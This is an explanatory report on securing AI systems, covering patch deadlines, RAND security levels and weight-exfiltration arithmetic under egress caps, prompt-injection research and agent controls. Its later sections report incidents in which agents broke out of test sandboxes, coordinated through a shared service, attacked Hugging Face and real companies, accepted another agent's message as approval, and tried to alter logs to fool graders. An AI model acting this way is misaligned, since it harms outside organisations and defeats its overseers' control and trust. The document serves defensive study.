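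The first response therefore has to be something an operator can do in minutes without a patch. The example service could reject the dangerous requests at the gateway, disconnect the inference servers from the network or stop the service. For a flaw in the tool server, it could withdraw the agents' credentials. If an intruder may already have got in, engineers should disconnect a machine but leave it on, because switching it off destroys the evidence in memory.

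Federal rules take some account of steps that reduce exposure to a flaw without fixing it. Under the directive, taking a machine off the public network extends the deadline from three days to 60 for a flaw that is automatable and gives total control, unless the flaw is on the KEV list, in which case the deadline stays at three days. Keeping the three-day deadline makes sense if the machine is still running on the internal network, where an intruder could reach it from another machine, but less sense if the operator has disconnected it from everything. FedRAMP no longer counts a flaw as reachable from the internet once the provider filters out the data that would trigger it, but it still expects the provider to remove KEV flaws on time.

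A new rule could set two deadlines for the most dangerous flaws. The operator would have to isolate the machine, block the attack or shut the service down within hours, and would then have several days to fix the flaw. The operator could take longer if the machine stays disconnected until it is repaired. The second deadline is necessary because filters that block attacks have gaps, and a temporary filter easily becomes permanent once the service is running normally.

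Isolation also has drawbacks. If a hospital switches off a tool that helps prioritise emergency patients, staff lose it immediately, even though an attack may never come. The hospital could instead disconnect the tool from the internet and keep it running for staff inside the building. The rule should therefore let the operator choose the method of isolation, and require a record of who chose it and when.

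### Whether operators can meet the deadlines

CISA's evidence that the three-day deadline is realistic comes from one large, unnamed agency. About 1% of the agency's vulnerabilities fell into the three-day tier, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Federal News Network and CyberScoop both report that CISA analysed a single agency, although AFCEA presents the 1% as a finding about federal agencies in general.

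According to Tenable, the analysis counted each flaw on each machine separately. An agency with 100,000 such findings would have about 1,000 to repair in three days and more than 60,000 that it could defer, which would free staff for the urgent work. But a single count doesn't show how often new flaws with a three-day deadline appear, or whether many appear at once.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV list at CISA and is now at the security company runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. He wrote on LinkedIn that he remained "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them today. The first deadlines support his prediction about frequency. ENKVA reported that, of the five flaws CISA added to the KEV list between 11 and 16 June, four had three-day deadlines and one had a two-week deadline. This doesn't contradict CISA's 1%, because KEV flaws are a small and dangerous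 minority of all flaws.

CISA still sets longer deadlines for some flaws. In August, it gave agencies three days to fix a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server that attackers can exploit remotely, and two weeks to fix a flaw from 2015 that attackers can exploit only if they already have access to the machine, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki.

Repairs have typically taken far longer than the new three-day limit. Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, which CISA officials cited, found that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to full repair rose to 43 days, about fourteen times the new limit. These figures, quoted by CyberScoop, cover organisations in general, so they don't establish how quickly an agency could make repairs when required to.

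Butera said CISA had discussed the new deadlines with several agencies and had chosen three days over 24 hours because it believed agencies could meet that deadline. Carpenter expects large organisations to struggle, especially those where a committee must approve each change. He also found few, if any, commercial scanners that could apply the directive's four questions.

The example service patched its servers in under three hours because all twenty run the same build, the company knew where they were and a release manager was on call. An agency with thousands of different machines has none of these advantages. Three days is a reasonable deadline for an operator with a few similar inference servers, but it is still unclear whether it is reasonable for every federal agency. CISA has committed to regularly reviewing the directive's results, and those reviews should provide better evidence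 than a count at one agency.

The "next upgrade" deadline at the other end of the table is also weak because it has no date, so an agency can leave the flaw unfixed for as long as it postpones the upgrade. FedRAMP handles this better. If a provider has not fully mitigated or removed a flaw within 192 days of evaluating it, or does not expect to, it must classify the flaw as an "accepted vulnerability" and explain the decision to its federal customers.

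### Exceptions and flaws without a patch

Operators sometimes cannot meet a deadline because the software's maker has not released a patch, the patch breaks the service, or the maker no longer supports the software. The inference framework Sarathi-Serve, for instance, still had no fix for its unsafe message handling in November 2025. An operator using it would have had to write its own fix, block access to the affected connection or switch to another framework.

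An exception should give the operator more time without leaving the flaw unguarded. The written record must include the reason for the delay, the temporary protection, the name of the person who accepted the risk and an expiry date. The operator should also test the temporary protection. At the example service, an engineer would send a harmless version of the attack through the gateway and confirm that the filter stops it. If no protection works and the flaw could expose the weights or a customer's data, the company should stop using the software until it has a fix.

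Repair deadlines are hardest to apply to flaws in a model's behaviour. Suppose testers find that a sentence planted in a support ticket can make the company's agent delete other tickets. The flaw has no CVE number, so the directive's table doesn't apply to it. Further training may make the agent obey such sentences less often, but no update can guarantee that it will ignore them all.

FedRAMP's rules cover this flaw, since they aren't limited to CVEs. An attacker can send a ticket from the internet, and the testers have shown that the attack works. If losing the tickets would debilitate the federal customer, the rating is N4 and the company has four days after the evaluation to lower it. The company can't retrain a one-trillion-parameter model in that time, but it can remove the agent's permission to delete tickets, after which the same planted sentence can do much less harm.

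A rule for model behaviour should therefore set a deadline for limiting what the agent can do and allow the operator to suspend the agent until those limits are in place. The company also has to repeat the test whenever it gives the agent a new tool or changes the model, because a later version may follow an instruction that the current one ignores.

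## Protecting model weights in storage and in use

The federal repair schemes don't rank flaws by the value of a stolen model, so an operator has to decide for itself how well to guard its weights. It first has to decide which attackers to guard against, because measures that stop a stranger from guessing passwords may not stop a bribed employee. Until it has done that, it can't tell whether its protections are sufficient.

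### Five attackers and five security levels

The usual terms for discussing weight security come from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary, such as guessing a password or exploiting an old flaw in unpatched software. Others include bribing an employee, picking up a computer's radio emissions and seizing the building with soldiers. RAND listed a vector if it found a real case, if most experts who commented thought it likely, or if several knew of cases that were not public.

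RAND then defined five attackers by their "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It used the experts' views to estimate how feasible each attack was for each attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A defence generally belongs to the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 on the attack the defence should stop. Eight of the 38 attacks are feasible only for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans for criminals and its own staff need not defend against those eight.

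| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encryption, a log of access to the weights, two-step login |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, hardware login keys, an outside penetration test |
| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
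| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware-protected computation, output limits built into hardware |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Each security level (SL) includes everything in the levels below it. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because stronger attackers know more flaws that nobody else has found. The top two categories of attacker, OC4 and OC5, differ largely in how much priority the operation gets. A leading state can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5.

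The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. On the top two levels, some thought SL3 was already enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder OC5. RAND offers its lists as a guide, not a compliance standard. The lists also don't replace repair deadlines, since SL2 gives production systems about 21 days to install a security update.

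A company reaches a security level only if its defences meet that level against every kind of attack. Strong defences against hacking do not make up for weak ones against bribery, because a thief needs only one route. The example service aims for SL3 because its weights are valuable enough to attract organised criminals and because SL2 does not cover insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level.

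### Fewer copies, encrypted in storage

The example service monitors the twenty-one copies of the weights in its store and on its servers, but it is more likely to lose a forgotten copy, such as a backup or an engineer's test file. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry task force on SL5, noted in the talk *Security* that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

At SL2, the company keeps weights only on servers and either blocks stray copies or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve each new copy. The engineer who started an extra inference server by hand would have had to wait for that approval before loading the weights onto it and comparing her two versions of the model. Delays like this are the rule's main drawback. The company gains little by removing copies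 from its inference servers, because each of those servers handles customers' traffic.

Encrypting stored weights protects them from a thief who takes a disk or copies the file. At SL2, the company uses 256-bit encryption and keeps the keys in a separate key-management system. This doesn't help if the thief also gets the key, or breaks into an inference server that has already decrypted the weights to use them. Decryption adds some time when a server loads the weights but none when it answers a request. Losing the key is a bigger risk than this delay, because the company could no longer use the stored file.

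### Computing on weights that the server cannot read

On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can read the memory and copy the weights from it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the hardware keep the weights from the rest of the server. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out what an accelerator, the specialised chip that runs the model, would have to do:

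1. When it starts, the accelerator checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, the built-in software that controls it.
2. It records what it has loaded and signs the record with a key protected inside the chip. This step is called attestation.
3. The machine that holds the weights checks the signed record before sending anything.
4. The weights arrive encrypted. The accelerator blocks the rest of the server from its memory and only then decrypts them.
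5. The accelerator encrypts its results before the rest of the server can reach them.

An intruder who controls the operating system or a dishonest administrator at a cloud provider then sees only encrypted data. The weights can still leak through approved software. An attacker might combine several operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that copies the weights out. The accelerator could refuse any sequence that the company has not approved, or the company could merge small operations into larger ones and check each of those as a whole.

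Chips on sale in early 2026 did not meet all these requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation depends on a protected area of the server's main processor, and commercial designs don't claim to resist physical attacks. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but RAND judged that it was not yet ready for production.

The encryption adds work while the model answers requests, so it can slow the service. Thiergart and colleagues give no measured figure, so the company running the example service should test its usual load with the protection on and off before buying hardware. If each server handled 10% fewer requests, the company would need 23 servers to do the work of 20, and would have three more copies of the weights to protect.

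### Two approvals and fewer people with access

When a command needs two people's approval, a single dishonest employee or stolen account can't carry it out. Two employees can still conspire, so the NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on suggests rotating who approves. A company can enforce two-person approval by splitting a decryption key between two people so that neither part works alone.

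The burden depends on which actions need approval. If two people had to approve every restart, patching twenty servers on that Saturday night would have taken forty approvals. The example service therefore lets its listed servers load signed weights automatically. It requires two people to approve a new copy, an export, or any change to the software that handles the weights.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. The number matters less if most of those people never access the weights directly. Engineers who only use the model can send it text and receive text. Researchers who train it further can send inputs, receive the results of the model's last layer and send back corrections without seeing the weights.

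These interfaces need careful design, because even if a function returns only one weight at a time, a program could call it a trillion times and copy the example service's whole model. For researchers who need complete freedom, RAND suggests a room where the computers have no outside connections and nobody may carry a storage device in or out. This keeps their work flexible, but it is expensive and hard to extend to many people.

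Higher security levels slow research more. In the most protected part of the network that Thiergart and colleagues propose, all code must pass tests and be signed before it runs, and researchers may not type commands interactively. A researcher who normally changes a line of code and sees the result within seconds would have to wait for the tests and the signature each time.

### Buildings, emissions and tampering

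Someone with physical access to a machine can often bypass its software protections. RAND gives the example of a $180 USB cable that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. At SL3, anyone walking from a public area to the machines must pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards search for intruders about once an hour, and a more thorough search for hidden devices takes place about once a month. The machines that store weights must not be shared with other organisations, so a company renting from a cloud provider must pay for whole machines. These measures do not slow the model's answers.

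States can also gather information from the radio signals that electronic equipment gives off. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that current data-centre standards rarely include adequate controls on these signals outside classified settings. NIST's July 2026 draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), does not fill this gap. It covers the computing environment and leaves the building, its power and cooling, the suppliers and the staff to separate work.

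Tamper detection covers the weight file, the server and the accelerator. When an inference server starts, its signature check catches an altered weight file. At SL3, the company also frequently compares each machine with a known-good configuration, which can reveal software that an intruder has added. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to detect physical interference, and suggest that the accelerators could respond by erasing their sensitive data. A false alarm would then take a server out of service until it had reloaded and checked the weights.

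A thief who only reads the weights changes nothing, so these checks may not detect the theft. SL3 therefore includes honeypots, which are decoys that no honest employee has a reason to open. The company could put a file with a tempting name beside the real weights and investigate every attempt to read it.

### How long a theft takes under an egress cap

Suppose an intruder controls one of the example service's inference servers and can send data out of the network. The weights take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Over an ordinary connection of one gigabit a second, the theft takes:

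8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

A theft that begins at midnight is over long before the day staff arrive. If the network lets only 10 gigabytes out each day, the same theft takes:

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes per day = 100 days

The cap has to surround the weight store and the servers together and cover every route out, including the one to the gateway. The company can't put it between the store and the servers, because every restart moves a full terabyte across that connection.

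The model's answers must use that route too. If each of the twenty servers sends an average of 1,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, the answers add up to 6.9 gigabytes a day. They fit under the cap, though with little room for growth. A much larger service that sends one million tokens a second has a different problem:

10^12 bytes ÷ (4 × 10^6 bytes per second) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days

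That service sends its customers about 346 gigabytes a day, so a cap of 10 gigabytes would shut it down. Any cap high enough for its answers would also let a terabyte of weights out in less than three days. Thiergart and colleagues say their cap assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they require other controls where it isn't. They also suggest sending less data, for instance by deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer crosses the boundary.

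A thief who replaced every answer with stolen data would be noticed immediately, because customers would complain. Hiding the weights in 1% of the large service's traffic would be less obvious and would take about 289 days. The company could not detect this with the cap, because total traffic would look normal. It would have to examine where the data was going and whether it looked like answers.

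The 100-day estimate is also optimistic, because a thief may not need the whole file. RAND points out that models still perform decently with only four bits per weight, which would halve the example service's file and cut the theft to 50 days. Many designs use only some parts of the model for each token, and RAND thinks that even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. It advises operators to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size, which would cut the theft to at most ten days.

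RAND proposes much tighter limits where researchers run their own code on the weights. One example keeps total output below 1% of the model's size per year, or 10 gigabytes for this model. The example service's inference servers may send that much in a day, which is acceptable only because they should return nothing but text. RAND's other example gives each researcher one gigabyte a month and allows perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to take a tenth of this model, but an intruder with all 50 accounts could take it in two months. The company should therefore cap the total as well as each person's share.

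RAND's experts disagreed more heatedly about output limits than about most measures. Some called them extremely useful with almost no side effects, while others said they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Either view can be right, depending on the service, because a cap works better the larger the model is and the less text it sends out.

Even a working cap only delays theft. The 100 days are little use unless somebody is reading the logs and can cut the connection. A cap set in software also fails if the intruder can change the setting, which is why RAND moves the limit into hardware at SL4. Network limits also don't stop a person from walking out with a disk.

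### The SL5 standard

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI laboratories, government and data-centre companies, is trying to make it achievable. Its draft standard (Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026) has 43 controls in 10 families. The task force adapted 42 of them from NIST's general catalogue of security controls and the other, an inventory of suppliers, from NIST's supply-chain guidance. Eleven of the controls concern systems and communications, and nine concern suppliers. The standard is voluntary.

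The draft is deliberately incomplete and starts with facilities, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare. Chip designers have to include security features before manufacturing begins, and builders have to plan shielding before construction, whereas a company can write new software in an emergency. The group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

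The attacker in the standard is comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. To resist such an attacker, the laboratory builds a network with no outside connections. "Weight Enclaves" inside the network, each within a single facility, hold the weights and run only signed code. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and staff must carry anything larger on encrypted disks. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different makers, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic. Two people with the highest internal clearance must be present in the protected area at all times.

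The example company could not stay in business under this design, because it sells its model's answers over the internet and the protected network has no public access. The group intended the design for a laboratory whose models do much of its AI research and are worth more to it in-house than on the market. Even there, the restrictions could be severe. Developers may want to train one model across several sites, which Thiergart and colleagues concede may be impossible if large amounts of data have to be moved on disks.

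The draft leaves several other questions open. It gives no figure for the output limit, and its authors doubt whether private background checks can replace government ones. It also lets the company's own security chief certify the building, and the authors ask whether such a certificate gives any real assurance.

Another obstacle is money. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would need tens of billions in funding. Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, doubts that companies will pay this without help, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and fall behind rivals who spend less on security. The essay therefore proposes that the US government help develop the tools first and leave the decision on whether to use them until later. This is sensible for parts that take a long time to produce, such as chips and buildings, because they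 wouldn't be ready in time if work started only after that decision, but it isn't evidence that any particular model needs SL5 today.

### The levels developers claim

The EU Code of Practice requires its signatories to plan for insiders and non-state outsiders. These are roughly the attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop, so a developer that planned only for SL2 would fall short, although the Code itself does not set a RAND level.

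Developers' published plans in 2025 were weaker than that. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned to reach SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, so they must now plan for insiders too.

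Actual practice may be better or worse than the plans. In May 2025, Thiergart, who works with the companies, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might have begun on SL4, and some were still far behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that the companies had not published their levels. The estimate is now more than a year old, and neither it nor Nevo's reading of company documents is an outside check.

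RAND's SL2 requires an accredited outside organisation to review the system and try to break in before anyone considers it secure. At SL3, a well-funded outside team also gets access to the design and code and plays the part of a dishonest employee. A developer that claims SL3 based only on its own assessment has therefore not met it. A customer can check a claim by asking who carried out the test, when, and how close the team came to the weights. Nobody could credibly have claimed SL5 in early 2026, because the accelerators it requires were not on sale.

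### Objections, and thefts that don't need the weights

A determined state may succeed whatever the operator does. States build tools once and use them many times, so each further attack costs them little, and RAND notes that most of their intrusions go undiscovered for years. The example service should therefore not promise customers that it can keep out a foreign intelligence service. It still has good reason to pay for SL3, which is meant to stop the criminals and dishonest employees who are more likely to attack it. The same measures also force a state to spend more and take greater risks. Thiergart adds that security matters even if foreign rivals have equally good models, because they could still sabotage the company's model or its training data.

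A more practical objection is that strict security slows research. Thiergart, who wants SL5, accepts that separating information as strictly as US government programmes do would make AI companies prohibitively unproductive. Government clearances take too long, many of the best engineers are not US citizens, and few of them want to move to a data centre in the desert. She would adapt government methods where possible and invent new ones elsewhere. Up to SL3, the requirements mainly burden people who study or change the weights. Colleagues who only send prompts to the model will notice little, so a company can be strict about the weights without slowing everyone else.

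Published weights need protection mainly from tampering. A hospital that runs such a model can check its copy against the developer's published hash and repeat the check each time the model starts.

A competitor can also imitate a secret model without stealing its weights. It sends the model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. An egress cap does not prevent this, because one billion tokens of answers take up four gigabytes, which the example service's twenty servers send out in about 14 hours. The competitor still has to pay for training, and the result may be worse than the original. At SL3, the company limits how many requests each account can make and watches for suspicious patterns, though a patient competitor can open many accounts. RAND's experts agreed that nobody knows how well such defences work.

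The methods used to build a model are even harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, lists 44 ways these methods can leak. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen may be enough. Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design, far too little data for a cap measured in gigabytes to stop.

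Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five security levels for such insights, separate from those for weights. They mainly propose dividing the knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete method. The first two levels mostly extend normal business practice, and the third adds formal secrecy grades and separate networks. The top two could restrict remote work, travel and ordinary conversation between researchers. The example service can restrict access to one file of weights with little objection, but its researchers need to discuss their methods to improve them. It should pick the few methods that a competitor could not easily work out and limit who knows those in full.

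## Limiting what agents and their tools can reach

An agent can do damage even if no one steals the weights, because its operator has given it access to other systems. The example service's support agent can read and change records in its customers' ticket systems. Training alone can't rule out misuse of that access, so the operator also has to limit which actions the software around the model will carry out.

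### How a tool call works

To get ticket 4817, the model writes a structured request that names a tool, such as "read ticket", and gives the ticket number. Before passing the request to the tool server, the agent runtime checks that the tool is on its list, that the request has the right form and that the current job allows it. The model never receives the credential that the tool server uses to log in.

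A harmful request can fail at three points. The model may decline to write it, the runtime may reject it, or the ticket system may refuse it because the credential lacks permission. The operator should rely most on the credential's limits, because they still apply if an attacker has misled the model and found a flaw in the runtime.

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server sends the runtime the name, description and accepted inputs of each of its tools. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool, and the runtime sends the call to the server. A company can therefore add a tool without writing new code for it. But whoever runs the server supplies the descriptions, and the model reads them before it makes any call. The protocol standardises the messages, and the operator decides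 which servers to trust.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions into text a model will read. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides them in data such as a web page, an email or a support ticket. The model receives this data and its real instructions as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell which parts to obey.

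*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack 13 leading models with such injections. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios, which covered coding, operating a computer and calling tools. To succeed, an attack had to change what the agent did without the user noticing. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

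A rate of 0.5% is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each planted ticket has a separate 0.5% chance of working and the attacker sends 100:

1 − 0.995^100 = 39%

At a success rate of 8.5% per ticket, an attacker who sends eight tickets has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since wording that fails once will often fail again. But an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it on other customers.

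Those rates are for models that developers have since replaced. Gray Swan, the security company that runs the competition, repeated it through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The competition also compares models without testing the filters and other defences that companies sell as add-ons.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tests such defences. Human competitors attacked ten models and five defences in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks. They had to plant text that made the agent carry out the attacker's task and still finish the user's. The shortest successful text for each challenge earned $200. The paper concludes that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past it. A supplier's test against a fixed list of old attacks is therefore weak evidence, and a buyer should ask whether the testers knew how the filter worked and could keep changing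 their attacks.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Agents can also go beyond their task without being attacked. OpenAI's July 2026 incident happened during internal tests of how well its models could exploit software flaws. The main model involved was a research model OpenAI never meant to release. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no permission to contact the others.

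The agents found previously unknown flaws in an internal service that all the sandboxes could reach. They used the service as a message board and to get onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the test. About 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies several missing or failed controls:

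- The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the shared service did.
- OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. They weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.
- A team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know what this meant. Staff repaired the service and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were online again.
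- The tests ran without the safeguards that OpenAI gives customers. In a later experiment, the customer version's software and instructions could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

The test itself also contributed. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with an impossible task and no approved way to give up kept looking for other routes.

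OpenAI has since restricted its research systems to approved outside destinations. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that high-risk code must now run in virtual machines behind two independent network barriers, and that technical controls should stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits. The reasoning monitors now cover all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI has also set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

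Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at the company for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and concentrated on what the agents did. OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The web version of their report starts the period on 26 June, which still leaves out the warning in May. OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident, so the monitors may do worse on behaviour nobody has seen before.

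Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, argue that long-standing practices such as stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have prevented the incident or reduced its harm. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. These views can both be right, because OpenAI's list supports the first view of the July incident, but a barrier that would have worked then may fail against a later model.

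### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs, six of which (about one in 23,500) got into the real systems of three organisations.

The models' task was to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told them in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not have to break through a barrier to reach the internet.

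In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached several hundred rows of its live data. Its written reasoning eventually identified the systems as real, but it continued the attack. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real computers during the hour or so it was online. An internal research model broke into a third organisation, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic thinks newer models may respond better but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. An operator shouldn't count on an agent noticing that it has reached systems outside the test.

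Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have checked every internet path beforehand, watched the logs as the tests ran and reviewed the records more thoroughly. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two victims Anthropic had made contact with by 30 July had noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and promised broader monitoring and stricter checks on suppliers. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) page also mentions a temporary halt in training and organisational changes.

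METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The problem is therefore not limited to these two cases, but a failure rate can't be calculated without the total number of runs.

### Listing tools and reviewing outside ones

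An operator can't limit tools it doesn't know about, so it should keep an inventory that records each tool, the server that provides it, the approved version, the agents that may call it and the person responsible. This prevents an agent from using a tool that somebody connected for a trial and forgot. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends regularly comparing a registry of approved agents with those running and refusing access to any agent that isn't in the registry. An inspector can make the same comparison for tools, then have an agent request an unlisted test tool to check that the runtime refuses.

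Reviewing outside tool servers guards against malicious tools and legitimate tools that become harmful after an update. Attackers publish tools under names that resemble legitimate ones. Models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so a misleading description can be enough to get an agent to use a tool. The reviewer therefore has to read the descriptions as well as the code.

The company then records a hash of the approved version and blocks any other version until someone has reviewed it. If the server can load new packages while running, the hash won't cover them, so the company should disable that feature. The company can't hash a server that runs on the supplier's own machines, so it can only compare the tool descriptions with the approved ones at each connection and limit what it sends. To test this control, an inspector changes one sentence in a test server's tool description.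 The runtime should stop offering the tool until someone has reviewed the change.

### Credentials that expire with the job

An agent's credentials determine how much an attacker gains by misleading it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits all that access, then changes contracts and approves payments. The records look normal because every action appears under a trusted agent's name.

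The agencies recommend credentials that cover only the resources a job needs and expire when it ends. For the support agent, that could mean a 30-minute credential that lets it read one customer's tickets and open repair orders but not delete anything. The ticket system should check the agent's permissions at every call, because a check made only at startup misses later changes.

Expiry also limits the harm from leaks. OpenAI's agents found 14 valid Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the public internet. Those credentials would have been useless if they had expired. Short-lived credentials don't prevent misuse while a job is running, though, and the service that issues them becomes a valuable target for attackers.

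An inspector can check that a credential from a finished job no longer works and that a current one cannot be used to retrieve another customer's ticket.

### Blocking unlisted destinations

An egress list specifies the addresses an agent's sandbox may contact, and the network blocks everything else. This prevents a misled agent from sending data to an unapproved address and an agent under test from reaching real systems.

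This control failed in different ways in the two companies' incidents. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but the network did not block it. OpenAI blocked direct access but left an indirect route through a shared service. The operator therefore has to check what each permitted service can reach. An agent can also leak data through a permitted destination, for example by publishing a secret on a public code site where it is allowed to write. The list of permitted destinations should therefore specify the account and action as well as the address.

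An inspector sets up a harmless outside address and tries to reach it from the sandbox, first directly and then through each permitted service. The inspector should do this before the first run and after every network change.

### Approval for actions that nobody can undo

Some actions cannot be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a record, making a payment or publishing software. The runtime should hold any request for such an action until a person approves it. The operator must decide in advance which actions need approval, because an agent left to decide could conclude that none do.

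The approval must also come through a channel that agents can't write to. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent paused because its task did not authorise harm to real systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation. At the example service, an engineer approves requests on a separate page after logging in with a hardware key. The page shows the exact request because the model's summary could leave out the dangerous part.

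People who receive too many approval requests start approving them without reading them, so a second model can screen the requests first. In early experiments, the reviewing model that OpenAI offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run it checked. But a planted instruction might mislead the reviewing model as well as the agent, so the reviewing model shouldn't give final approval for an action that can't be undone.

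An inspector asks an agent to delete a test record and has a second agent send a message approving the deletion. The record should still be there afterward. The inspector should also check how long people take to approve requests, since a long series of two-second approvals suggests that nobody is reading them.

### Logs the agent cannot alter

If an agent can edit its own log, investigators may never learn what it did. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to fool the program grading the test. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see.

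The runtime and the tool server should write their logs to storage the agent can't write to. Each entry should include the person or job that started the work, because the agent's name alone doesn't show whose request it was carrying out. An inspector tries to change an entry using the agent's credential, then compares the tool server's log with the ticket system's record and asks for an explanation of any deletion that appears in only one of them.

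### A stop procedure that staff have practised

To stop an agent, staff have to close its program, withdraw its credentials, stop any other agents it started, clear its waiting jobs and prevent an automatic restart. This limits how long the damage continues after someone notices it.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both periods run out, an agent making five tool calls a minute will have made 300 calls. That may be acceptable for an agent that only reads documents, but one that can change customers' records should stop automatically on a severe alert. Staff can restart it if the alarm was false. OpenAI is also working towards automatic shutdown.

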